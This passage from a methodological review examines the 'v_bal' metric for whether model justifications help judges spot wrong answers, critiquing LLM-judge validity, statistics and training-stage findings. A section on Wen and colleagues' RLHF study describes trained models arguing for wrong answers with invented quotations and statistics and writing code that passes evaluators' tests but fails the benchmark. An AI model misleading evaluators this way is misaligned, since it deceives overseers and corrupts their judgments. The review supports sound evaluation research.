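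A change of prompt alone can affect a model's verdict. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority preference changed in 5 of 20 cases. This matters for v_bal because the definition allows the two verdicts to come from different raters, or from one model working in different ways. In most of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues ask the model to think step by step before judging the answer alone, but not before judging it with the justification. A model that ignored the justification and always gave the same verdict to the same prompt might still not score 0.5, because thinking step by step could change its verdict.

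The score v_bal rises when a justification exposes errors and falls when one misleads. But it also depends on the rater's own ability and consistency, so you can't tell from the score alone how much the justification helped.

### Small and empty cells

If a cell has no answers, its score is zero divided by zero, so v_bal is undefined. This is most likely with a very accurate model, which produces few wrong answers, or a very accurate rater, who puts few answers in the FP and FN cells.

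The published figures may contain an example of this. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model Qwen3 is right 97.8% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report cell scores of 0.967 for TP, 0.927 for FN, 0.355 for TN and 0.157 for FP, all averaged over three raters. These scores average 0.60, but the paper gives v_bal as 0.653. One rater may have accepted none of the wrong answers at first, leaving its FP cell empty, and the software may have averaged that rater's other three cells instead. If those three cells had typical scores, v_bal would be 0.651. This is a guess, and it is hard to check because the tables give cell scores but not the number of answers in each cell.

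Leaving out an empty cell would also change what the score means. Without the FP cell, a rater who accepts everything scores 1 for TP, 1 for FN and 0 for TN, an average of 0.67. Someone who takes 0.5 to mean an uninformative verdict would read 0.67 as a modest success. If the TP cell were empty instead, the same rater would score 0.33.

A less obvious problem is that a cell with only a few answers makes the score imprecise. In the worked example, treating the verdicts as independent and the cells as fixed gives v_bal a standard error of about 0.057, so a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.74. The 20 wrong answers are a tenth of the total but account for about 90% of the variance, so adding another thousand correct answers would hardly narrow the interval.

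Even that interval is probably too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the usual error bars on simulated evaluations and found that they fail on small samples. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst when a rater gets everything right or everything wrong, because the usual formula then gives an error of zero. If a cell contains four wrong answers and the rater misses all of them, the formula gives a success rate of 0% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 49%.

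They also warn about clustered questions, such as several questions on one passage of text. Verdicts within a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of verdicts on unrelated questions. A similar problem arises when three raters judge the same four incorrect answers. They give twelve verdicts, but one unusually well-hidden error may fool all three raters.

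Researchers can avoid very small cells by choosing enough answers for each one. For their experiment with people, Zhu and colleagues picked 40 answers, ten for each cell. When the cells are equal in size, v_bal is the share of all answers that the rater judges correctly. However, filling the rare cells can require searching through many answers. In the worked example, only 8 of 200 answers fall into the TN cell, so finding 50 would require about 1,250 answers.

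### Comparing two scores from the same rater

A change in v_bal is more informative than its level when only the justifications differ and the rater, the answers and the answer-only verdicts stay the same. Every answer then remains in its cell, and the rater's own ability contributes to both scores. The rater who ignores the justifications and is right 80% of the time would score about 0.8 with either the original justifications or any rewritten ones. The difference would correctly be close to zero, even though both scores would be misleadingly high.

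Zhu and colleagues can make this kind of comparison when they rewrite a model's justifications without changing its answers. A comparison between two models is harder to interpret because each makes its own mistakes. If one model's few errors are all subtle, raters may miss them no matter how clear its justifications are.

A change for one rater can still be noise. If the rater in the worked example caught one more error in the TN cell and one more in the FP cell, v_bal would rise by more than 0.05 because of two verdicts out of 200. The size of the change also depends on the rater. Someone who scores 0.8 without reading the justifications can gain at most 0.2 from them, while a weaker rater has more room to improve.

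A more direct check would be to collect a second answer-only verdict and calculate v_bal from that, as if the rater had read an empty justification. If the real justification helps, it should produce a higher score. The experiment with people comes close to this check. The 40 answers were sorted into cells using language models' answer-only verdicts, and people then judged them with and without justifications. They were right 80.9% of the time with the justifications, which would be a v_bal of about 0.81, and 83.6% of the time without them. With only 19 participants, who each judged eight answers in each condition, the drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications raised the score.

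## Human raters and language models used in their place

Calculating v_bal requires two verdicts on every answer, and Zhu and colleagues score thousands of answers. Collecting those verdicts from people would be slow and expensive, so most of their experiments use language models as raters, known as LLM judges. The scores apply to human readers only if the judges respond to justifications much as people do, which Zhu and colleagues checked in a small experiment on students.

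### Nineteen students and three judges

The experiment used 40 answers to problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions, with ten answers in each of the four v_bal cells. The 19 participants were university students who had passed a screening test, in which they read six solutions written by a language model, decided whether each was correct and located the faulty step in any that was not. To pass, they had to assess correctly the solutions to at least four of five competition problems and to one easier problem. The participants were therefore already good at checking a model's justifications.

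Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them, alternating between the two, and never saw the same problem twice. A timer warned them after three minutes and cut them off after four. They could not use scratch paper, calculators, search engines or chatbots. They earned between 60 and 100 yuan, depending strongly on their accuracy. Ordinary chatbot users have better tools than these students did, but they usually have less reason to look for mistakes.

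The judges were GPT-4.1-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. They judged all 40 answers with and without justifications, sometimes answering yes or no directly and sometimes reasoning briefly first.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two raters who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, so raw agreement can look impressive when it means nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

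κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose a student and a judge each accept half the answers and agree on 75% of them. Then p_e is 0.5, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues calculated kappa by pairing every student verdict with every judge verdict on the same answer. The table shows averages over the three judges. Its last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the kappa that would be expected if students and judges made their mistakes independently.

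| Condition and method of judging | Judges' accuracy | Students' accuracy | Kappa | Kappa expected from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, direct verdict | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.065 | 0.07 |
| Answer only, after reasoning | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.481 | 0.47 |
| With justification, direct verdict | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.501 | 0.43 |
| With justification, after reasoning | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.488 | 0.50 |

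Zhu and colleagues attribute the near-zero agreement in the top row to a mismatch in ability that reasoning repairs, but their selection of answers would have produced much of that mismatch. They sorted answers into cells using language models' direct answer-only verdicts, so they picked half of the 40 because those verdicts were wrong. This makes accuracy near 50% and kappa near zero almost inevitable.

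The same selection exaggerates the rise from 55.0% to 84.8% when direct judges see the justifications, because some of that rise is regression to the mean. Zhu and colleagues take the rise as a sign that justifications help weaker raters substantially.

### Reasoning in one condition only

For their later experiments, Zhu and colleagues used the method with the higher kappa in each condition. The judge reasons first when it sees only the answer, but gives a direct verdict when it also sees the justification. The choice for answers with justifications was based on a kappa difference of 0.013. Two judges agreed with the students slightly more when they answered directly, while GPT-4.1-mini agreed more after reasoning (0.501 against 0.438).

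This choice largely determines how useful the justifications appear to be.

| Rater | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy with justification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, direct both times | 55.0% | 84.8% | +29.8 points |
| Judges, reasoning both times | 85.0% | 90.8% | +5.8 points |
| Judges, reasoning for answer only (adopted) | 85.0% | 84.8% | −0.2 points |
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% | −2.7 points |

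One argument for the adopted method is that someone who sees only an answer has to work through the problem, while someone who also sees a solution can just read it. But the method then compares the judge's own reasoning with the model's, rather than comparing judgments made with and without a justification. A judge may miss an error in the justification because the text made it hard to see or because the judge had no chance to think. The adopted method comes closest to the students' result, but that result is very uncertain.

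### How good is a kappa of 0.5?

The paper's abstract describes the agreement as high. On the widely used Landis–Koch scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and 0.80 as the minimum in many texts.

A better comparison is with how well people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behavior in AI responses, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) similarly compares 54 judges with a human average of 0.801. Zhu and colleagues don't report how well students agreed with each other, although an average of three or four students judged each answer in each condition. Their agreement might not have been high, since two students who were each right 83.6% of the time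 and made independent mistakes would have a kappa of only about 0.45. In that case, the judges would agree with students about as well as students agree with each other.

A more serious problem is that kappa here mostly reflects accuracy. Two raters who are usually right will usually agree, even if they are wrong about different answers. If half the answers are correct, each rater accepts about half, and their mistakes are independent, the expected kappa is (2a − 1)(2h − 1), where *a* is the judge's accuracy and *h* is the student's. The last column of the kappa table lists the values from this formula, which are close to the reported figures in three of the four rows.

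Error consistency, a version of kappa that researchers use to compare people with image-recognition models, measures whether two raters fail on the same items more often than their accuracies predict. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), pairs of people averaged 0.489. A rough calculation from Zhu and colleagues' averages gives about 0.12 for direct verdicts with justifications and near zero for the other three rows.

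The main hint of shared mistakes comes from Claude-Haiku-4.5. Its direct verdicts on answers with justifications were right only 79.5% of the time, but its kappa with the students was 0.529, well above the 0.36 expected from accuracy. With so few judgments, this could be chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the wrong answers that fool people also fool the judge, which is what matters for error verifiability.

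### What the students' verdicts leave open

The students' accuracies correspond to 127 correct verdicts out of 152 without justifications and 123 out of 152 with them, so the difference of 2.7 points comes from four verdicts. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, and a 95% interval runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 6. Justifications may have hurt the students slightly, or may have helped them as much as they helped the judges who reasoned both times.

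Zhu and colleagues also do not report the students' accuracy separately for correct and wrong answers, so readers cannot tell from the overall figures whether the students became more likely to accept answers in general. The study's software recorded each answer's cell, so the researchers could have calculated this split.

### Fluent reasoning can mislead judges too

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested more directly whether wrong reasoning persuades language models. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, they gave language model judges answers with and without the reasoning that produced them. The judges rated each answer's correctness as certain or uncertain, and "uncertain" counted as a rejection. The table gives results for factual questions that people had asked Google, converted to acceptance rates. Each entry shows the rate without the reasoning and then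 with it.

| Judge | H, answers by Qwen3-8B | F, answers by Qwen3-8B | F, answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted far more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. Of the three stronger judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at separating Qwen3-8B's correct answers from its wrong ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that stronger judges can use reasoning as evidence, and Claude's raw accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but its H − F fell from 62 points to 48. Most of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, so a judge could improve its accuracy just by rejecting more of them. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge in the table accepted many more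 wrong answers.

The judges also reacted to features of the text that were irrelevant to the answer. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but unrelated statements at the start of the reasoning, such as one giving the length of the Earth's orbit, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on questions about images. An ordinary explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 12.7 points and of correct answers by 10.7. Most judges became more lenient, but there was no clear average change in d′, which measures how well they distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques worked no better than ordinary explanations.

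Kim and colleagues' participants also accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, when they saw explanations. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, and neither Tu nor Cai had people judge the same answers. Model judges also vary, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they were given the explanations.

Persuasive explanations can still mislead judges who know the answer. Cai and colleagues' judges answered 93.2% of a set of easy questions correctly, but persuasive explanations cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to work out their own answer first helped on average, but not for every judge. These results are a reason to be wary of a method in which the judge reasons only when there is no justification to read.

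### Comparisons may survive when levels do not

A judge can misestimate how many errors people catch and still correctly identify which of two justifications helps them more. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) shows that a judge will rank two kinds of justification correctly if its error in estimating people's results differs between them by less than the true gap. Suppose people would score 0.70 with one model's justifications and 0.66 with another's. A judge that overestimates both scores by 0.10 gets the order right. But if the second model's justifications are especially easy for the judge to check, and it overestimates their score by 0.16 while still overestimating the first by 0.10, the order reverses.

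Kenny and colleagues used 14 language models in place of human participants in five earlier experiments. In one, on explanations that help people improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models tended toward the human ranking, but only five did so clearly. The human groups differed only slightly in that experiment, which makes their order hard to reproduce.

Language models did worse as stand-ins for people in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026). The paper compared them with published data on how often people chose to rely on an AI's unfinished answer instead of looking the answer up. In its more carefully controlled test, the most accurate model missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have given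 an error of only 4.6. The models were fairly old and had at most 72 billion parameters, so newer ones may do better.

### When the judge knows more than the reader

On the 40 mathematics problems, reasoning judges and students were almost equally accurate without justifications, at 85.0% and 83.6%. This comparison covers only screened students and competition problems. Zhu and colleagues tested no people on factual questions, which make up three of the five question sets they use to score models.

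On factual questions, a judge may have much more knowledge than the reader. A judge with the true figures will reject the paragraph about gorillas' hair, which counts as a success under v_bal even though the justification gives most readers no way to find the error. A strong judge can make justifications look easier to check than they are, and can hide differences between them because it catches the errors whichever justification it reads. A judge that is too weak can make justifications look harder to check than they are, as Qwen3-8B did when the reasoning led it to accept 86% of wrong answers.

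Asking a strong model to pretend to know less may not make it answer like a less knowledgeable person. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot unlearn what it knows, so its expertise keeps shaping its answers even when it plays a novice. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found that real pupils averaged 68.7% on a Norwegian reading test, while models given a basic instruction to imitate them scored almost perfectly. More capable models were worse at imitating the pupils.

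Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the leading models did. But random guesses don't reflect which questions children find hard, so a judge needs to match readers on more than overall accuracy. It should also accept the same wrong answers, and researchers would need to test this with the intended readers in each subject.

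## Scores across models and stages of training

Language models become more accurate when developers train them further or make them bigger. Zhu and colleagues used v_bal to test whether this also makes the models' mistakes easier to spot. They concluded that it does not, because accuracy rises a great deal while v_bal stays flat or gets worse. The figures in their appendix only partly support this. Further training raised v_bal in every case they report, though not because the judges caught more wrong answers. Stronger models tended to have lower v_bal, but some made very few errors, and those errors may have been inherently harder to spot.

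### From base model to finished model

Zhu and colleagues followed two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through four stages of training. The first stage is the base model, which has only learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers to example questions. In the third, preference optimization, they adjust the model to favor the answer that people, or another model, preferred in each pair of answers to the same question. The fourth stage is the finished model that the developers released.

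The table compares the base and finished models on four tests: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH500 (competition mathematics), and MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro (both multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). The scores are averages over the three LLM judges. A high FP score is good because it means the judges caught errors they had first missed.

| Model and test | Accuracy | v_bal | TP | FN | TN | FP |
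|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, GSM8K | 32.4% → 88.2% | 0.737 → 0.839 | 0.716 → 0.974 | 0.633 → 0.897 | 0.897 → 0.830 | 0.703 → 0.656 |
| Tulu, MATH500 | 15.7% → 48.8% | 0.691 → 0.782 | 0.706 → 0.909 | 0.398 → 0.743 | 0.937 → 0.871 | 0.724 → 0.606 |
| Tulu, MMLU | 41.5% → 62.8% | 0.557 → 0.648 | 0.777 → 0.941 | 0.312 → 0.494 | 0.842 → 0.835 | 0.298 → 0.320 |
| Tulu, MMLU-Pro | 25.3% → 38.4% | 0.572 → 0.700 | 0.750 → 0.891 | 0.217 → 0.532 | 0.908 → 0.862 | 0.413 → 0.514 |
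| OLMo, GSM8K | 30.8% → 75.4% | 0.672 → 0.781 | 0.766 → 0.892 | 0.569 → 0.870 | 0.909 → 0.820 | 0.442 → 0.541 |
| OLMo, MATH500 | 14.3% → 32.9% | 0.653 → 0.765 | 0.742 → 0.821 | 0.285 → 0.622 | 0.945 → 0.907 | 0.639 → 0.710 |
| OLMo, MMLU | 35.8% → 56.3% | 0.601 → 0.654 | 0.779 → 0.890 | 0.239 → 0.405 | 0.908 → 0.844 | 0.476 → 0.479 |
| OLMo, MMLU-Pro | 15.0% → 28.6% | 0.582 → 0.678 | 0.646 → 0.848 | 0.204 → 0.364 | 0.929 → 0.919 | 0.549 → 0.581 |

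v_bal rose during post-training in all eight rows, by 0.05 to 0.13, although Zhu and colleagues write that it "changes little throughout post-training". The average gain, about 0.10, is larger than the average gain from either of the rewriting methods they present as successes. Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the post-training gain (0.08).

The gain came from correct answers, which judges became much better at recognizing. They became no better at catching wrong answers. On average, the FN score rose by 0.26 and the TP score by 0.16, while the FP score rose by only 0.02. The TN score fell in every row, by an average of 0.05. The models improved on v_bal, which gives correct answers half the weight, but someone who mainly wants justifications to expose mistakes could fairly call this stagnation.

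Base models' justifications for correct answers had a lot of room to improve. After reading base Tulu's reasoning on GSM8K, judges rejected 28% of the correct answers they had previously accepted. Base models aren't trained to answer questions, and they may well reach a correct answer in muddled text. Fine-tuning on clear examples would fix that without making errors any easier to spot.

### Does preference optimization hide errors?

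On GSM8K, Tulu's v_bal fell from 0.854 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.823 after preference optimization, and its FP score fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference optimization makes all of a model's writing more fluent, which removes the cues that would otherwise reveal a wrong answer.

At this step, v_bal fell for both models on GSM8K and rose for both on the other three tests. The scores for wrong answers support the claim better. The TN score fell in all eight comparisons and the FP score in six, each by about 0.04 on average. Tulu then regained almost half of its FP loss on GSM8K in the last stage of training.

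The fall could be due to fluency or to a change in which answers the model got wrong. Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.9% to 82.2% at this step, which removed about half of its errors, and training may correct the obvious errors first. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and judges catch 72 of them. If further training corrects 30 of those 72 and leaves the justifications for the other errors unchanged, judges catch 42 of the remaining 70, and the detection rate drops from 72% to 60%.

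The same model's scores also vary within the paper. The finished Tulu model has a v_bal of 0.839 on GSM8K in the table of training stages, 0.788 in the comparison of seven models and 0.757 as the starting point for the rewriting experiments. Its FP scores in the three places are 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424. Zhu and colleagues do not explain these differences, which are larger than the drop they attribute to preference optimization, so that drop is weak evidence by itself. The fall in TN scores is less likely to be noise because it appears in both models and all four tests, but it could still come from the change in errors.

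### Seven models on five tests

The second comparison adds Llama3.1-8B and four models that Zhu and colleagues call frontier models: Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama4-Maverick and Grok-4. They list the full name of "Qwen3" as Qwen3-8B, however, which is about the same size as the three small models. The comparison also adds a fifth test, TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw confident but false answers. Each entry below gives v_bal, with accuracy in brackets.

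| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.804 (78%) | 0.764 (47%) | 0.629 (62%) | 0.626 (40%) | 0.640 (55%) |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 0.788 (88%) | 0.782 (49%) | 0.648 (63%) | 0.700 (38%) | 0.667 (39%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.760 (75%) | 0.765 (33%) | 0.654 (56%) | 0.678 (29%) | 0.669 (42%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.653 (98%) | 0.516 (98%) | 0.639 (71%) | 0.663 (51%) | 0.673 (66%) |
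| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.569 (96%) | 0.567 (99%) | 0.563 (83%) | 0.620 (79%) | 0.572 (83%) |
| Llama4-Maverick | 0.640 (97%) | 0.833 (90%) | 0.590 (77%) | 0.639 (80%) | 0.603 (72%) |
| Grok-4 | 0.627 (93%) | 0.765 (79%) | 0.539 (72%) | 0.615 (69%) | 0.553 (78%) |

Zhu and colleagues report that more accurate models have lower v_bal on all five tests. The rank correlation between accuracy and v_bal is negative on every test, but it ranges from −0.79 on MMLU to −0.37 on MATH500. With only seven models, it has to reach about −0.79 to be statistically significant. Llama4-Maverick answers 90% of the MATH500 problems correctly, yet its v_bal on that test is the highest in the whole table. OLMo2-7B, which they single out as an example of a weak model that often scores highest, comes first only on MMLU, and each of the five tests has a different top scorer.

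Replacing Qwen3-8B's printed v_bal on GSM8K with the average of its cell scores (0.60) would move the model from fourth place to sixth and slightly strengthen the negative trend on that dataset.

With Qwen3-8B counted as a small model, all four small models score higher than all three large ones on MMLU and TruthfulQA. The MMLU cell scores, averaged within each group, show where the difference comes from.

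| MMLU | TP | FN | TN | FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Three larger models | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

After reading a large model's justification, the judges accepted most answers, right or wrong. They accepted 90% of the correct answers they had first rejected, far more than with the small models. But they also still accepted 90% of the wrong answers they had first accepted, and switched to accepting 72% of the wrong answers they had first rejected. DeepSeek-V3's justifications on GSM8K had a similar effect. Their FP score was 0.073 and their TN score was 0.263, so the judges rejected few of the wrong answers they had first accepted, and switched to accepting most of the wrong answers they had first rejected.

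These seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published v_bal scores for newer ones.

### Few errors, and perhaps harder ones

A model that is right on 98% of 200 questions makes about four mistakes, and half of v_bal depends on how those four are split between the TN and FP cells. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B would have four wrong answers and DeepSeek-V3 three, though the exact numbers are uncertain because some reported accuracies, such as 97.8%, are impossible with exactly 200 answers. These two models have the lowest v_bal on MATH500, and the negative trend between accuracy and v_bal there depends on them. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones tend to have higher v_bal.

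A small number of errors cannot explain the results on the factual tests, because every model made at least 33 errors on each test, and Grok-4 made about 57 on MMLU. But even with a larger sample, the models would still make different errors.

Stronger models could score lower than weaker ones even if their justifications revealed errors just as well or somewhat better, because their errors are mostly on questions that are difficult for the judges too. All three judges are small, inexpensive versions of their makers' models, so if Grok-4 gets a question wrong, there is a fair chance that they cannot answer it either. Weaker models also get easy questions wrong, and a judge can spot those mistakes without help from the justification.

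Mistakes in grading would have the same effect. If the answer key is wrong or the grading program fails to recognize a correct answer, that answer counts as an error, and a judge who rightly accepts it counts as fooled. Such cases make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors because it makes fewer real ones. Grok-4's accuracy on MMLU was 71.6%, barely above Qwen3-8B's 71.2%. That is surprisingly low for a leading model of 2025, and it would be worth checking how many of its "wrong" answers were really wrong.

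If people who read strong models' justifications accept almost all of the remaining mistakes, the low scores are a problem whatever their cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. Developers could train models to write differently if fluent writing makes errors hard to notice, but better writing may help only a little if the questions are too hard for the reader. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that future studies will need to separate the effect of a justification's content from the effect of model capability. One such study could collect justifications from several models for the same wrong answer to the same question.

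### Picking the best of five answers

Developers can also improve a model's output without training it, by generating several answers and choosing one. Zhu and colleagues tested this on MATH500 and MMLU-Pro with three small models, all those from 2024 and 2025 except Qwen3-8B. For each question they generated 20 answers, drew five at random and picked one of the five. They repeated this ten times with 200 questions each, using Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the only judge.

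Compared with picking an answer at random, none of eight other rules raised v_bal for all three models on both tests. Four of the rules were to take the shortest answer, the longest, the one with the fewest steps, and the one with the most. Three others used different measures of the model's confidence in each answer, and the last asked the model to choose.

Choosing the answer that the model rated most likely to be true raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and test, by 2 to 9 percentage points. The change in v_bal ranged from −0.050 to +0.060. For Llama3.1-8B on MATH500, accuracy rose by 4.0 points while v_bal fell by 0.050, so either the justifications became less useful to the judge or the errors became harder to find.

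Length had a more consistent effect, though its direction depended on the test. Choosing the answer with the most steps raised v_bal for all three models on MATH500, by 0.026 to 0.047, while choosing the shortest answer raised it for all three on MMLU-Pro, by 0.010 to 0.037. Perhaps extra steps in a calculation give the judge more to check, while extra sentences about facts give it more unsupported claims to accept. But the gains are small, and with eight rules and two tests, some such patterns will appear by chance. One rule, which picks the text to which the model assigns the highest probability, changed both accuracy and v_bal by less than 0.001 for every model on MATH500, so it probably did not run as intended there.

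### People judging a model before and after training

An earlier experiment with people came closer to comparing justifications for the same wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers usually collect human ratings of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the model can get high ratings by sounding right.

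In one task, a small language model answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models, one based on judgments of arguments like these and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote short programs and was rewarded if a program passed the two easiest tests for that problem.

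The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers about the passages and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For each task, they judged both models' answers to 250 questions.

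| Task and reward | Change in share of answers people approved | People's error rate | F, wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, although the answers were hardly more often correct. With general preferences as the reward, about half of the model's answers were right both before and after training, so greater leniency alone would have left people's error rate unchanged. The error rate rose instead, which corresponds to a fall in H − F from about 18 points to about 4.

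Wen and colleagues calculated F only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This largely removes the problem that stronger models make their mistakes on harder questions. Each question on the passages had just two options, so both versions of the model must have argued for the same wrong answer. The rise of about 24 points in F therefore comes from changes in the arguments, not from changes in which questions the model got wrong.

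Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had noticeable flaws. One began by defending option A and ended by defending B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. To support a wrong answer about the funding of academic journals, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator accepted the answer and wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

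The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people had to rely on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

### Was the training realistic?

The conclusion that ordinary RLHF has this effect is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the model had received only the start of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could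 not check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training for the setup with general preferences, one of the three. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain much of why accuracy didn't improve originally, but some of the original result depended on using Llama 2 or on answering without reasoning first.

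The original researchers replied that they had limited information deliberately, since real evaluators also lack the time to read everything. Chandna and colleagues point out that this explanation doesn't appear in the 2024 paper. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to using this experiment as evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

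The critics did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so nobody knows how readers would respond to the model from the corrected training. Their criticism also doesn't undermine the original human judgments. Those evaluators could see the whole passage, and they accepted the same wrong answers far more often when the arguments came from the trained model. The original experiment is still good evidence that the way a model argues for a wrong answer can greatly affect whether readers accept it, but much weaker evidence that standard preference training makes models argue for wrong answers more convincingly.

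A smaller test in the 2024 paper fits this reading. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead of for seeming correct, accuracy improved and F rose much less. On the passages, people found the resulting arguments unconvincing and often answered that they were unsure.

### Another measure with the same name

Zhu and colleagues cite a second paper, *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026), which found no link between accuracy and "verifiability" but defines the term differently. Aggarwal and colleagues gave one model's written reasoning to ten smaller models, which then answered the same question. Their verifiability score is the percentage of cases in which a smaller model reaches the first model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

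A wrong answer gets a perfect score on Aggarwal and colleagues' measure if its reasoning leads all ten models to the same answer. Under v_bal, judges who accept that answer would lower the TN and FP scores. Aggarwal and colleagues' measure therefore shows how reliably other models reach the same answer from a model's reasoning. It also lacks an equivalent of the answer-only condition, so a smaller model that would have found the answer unaided still counts in the reasoning's favor. On GSM8K, the five stronger readers reached Gemma3-27B's answer 91.5% of the time, and the five weaker ones 67.5%.

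Their other score, reusability, rewards persuasion even more. It counts both the cases where sound reasoning corrects a smaller model's wrong answer and those where deliberately corrupted reasoning changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared four models on five tests and ranked them by accuracy and by verifiability. The two rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.20, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The researchers take this as evidence that accuracy leaderboards don't capture something about reasoning. Four models are too few to establish this, because two unrelated rankings of four models will match exactly one time in 24.

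A later version of the work, with receiving models of up to 70 billion parameters, reports separately how often reasoning helped and how often it harmed. On GSM8K, sound reasoning corrected 73.2% of the errors the receiving models made on their own, and corrupted reasoning overturned 49.2% of their correct answers. On ARC, a set of science questions, the figures were 64.0% and 27.9%. Aggarwal and colleagues now advise against treating a high rate of agreement as a sign of quality, because reasoning can be just as reliable at leading other models to wrong answers as to right ones.

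## Rewriting justifications so that errors show

To test justifications separately from answers, Zhu and colleagues left each answer unchanged and rewrote only its justification. They took the answers from three small models, Llama3.1-8B, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, and usually rewrote the justifications with Tulu3.1-8B. The same three LLM judges scored the rewritten justifications, but no people read them.

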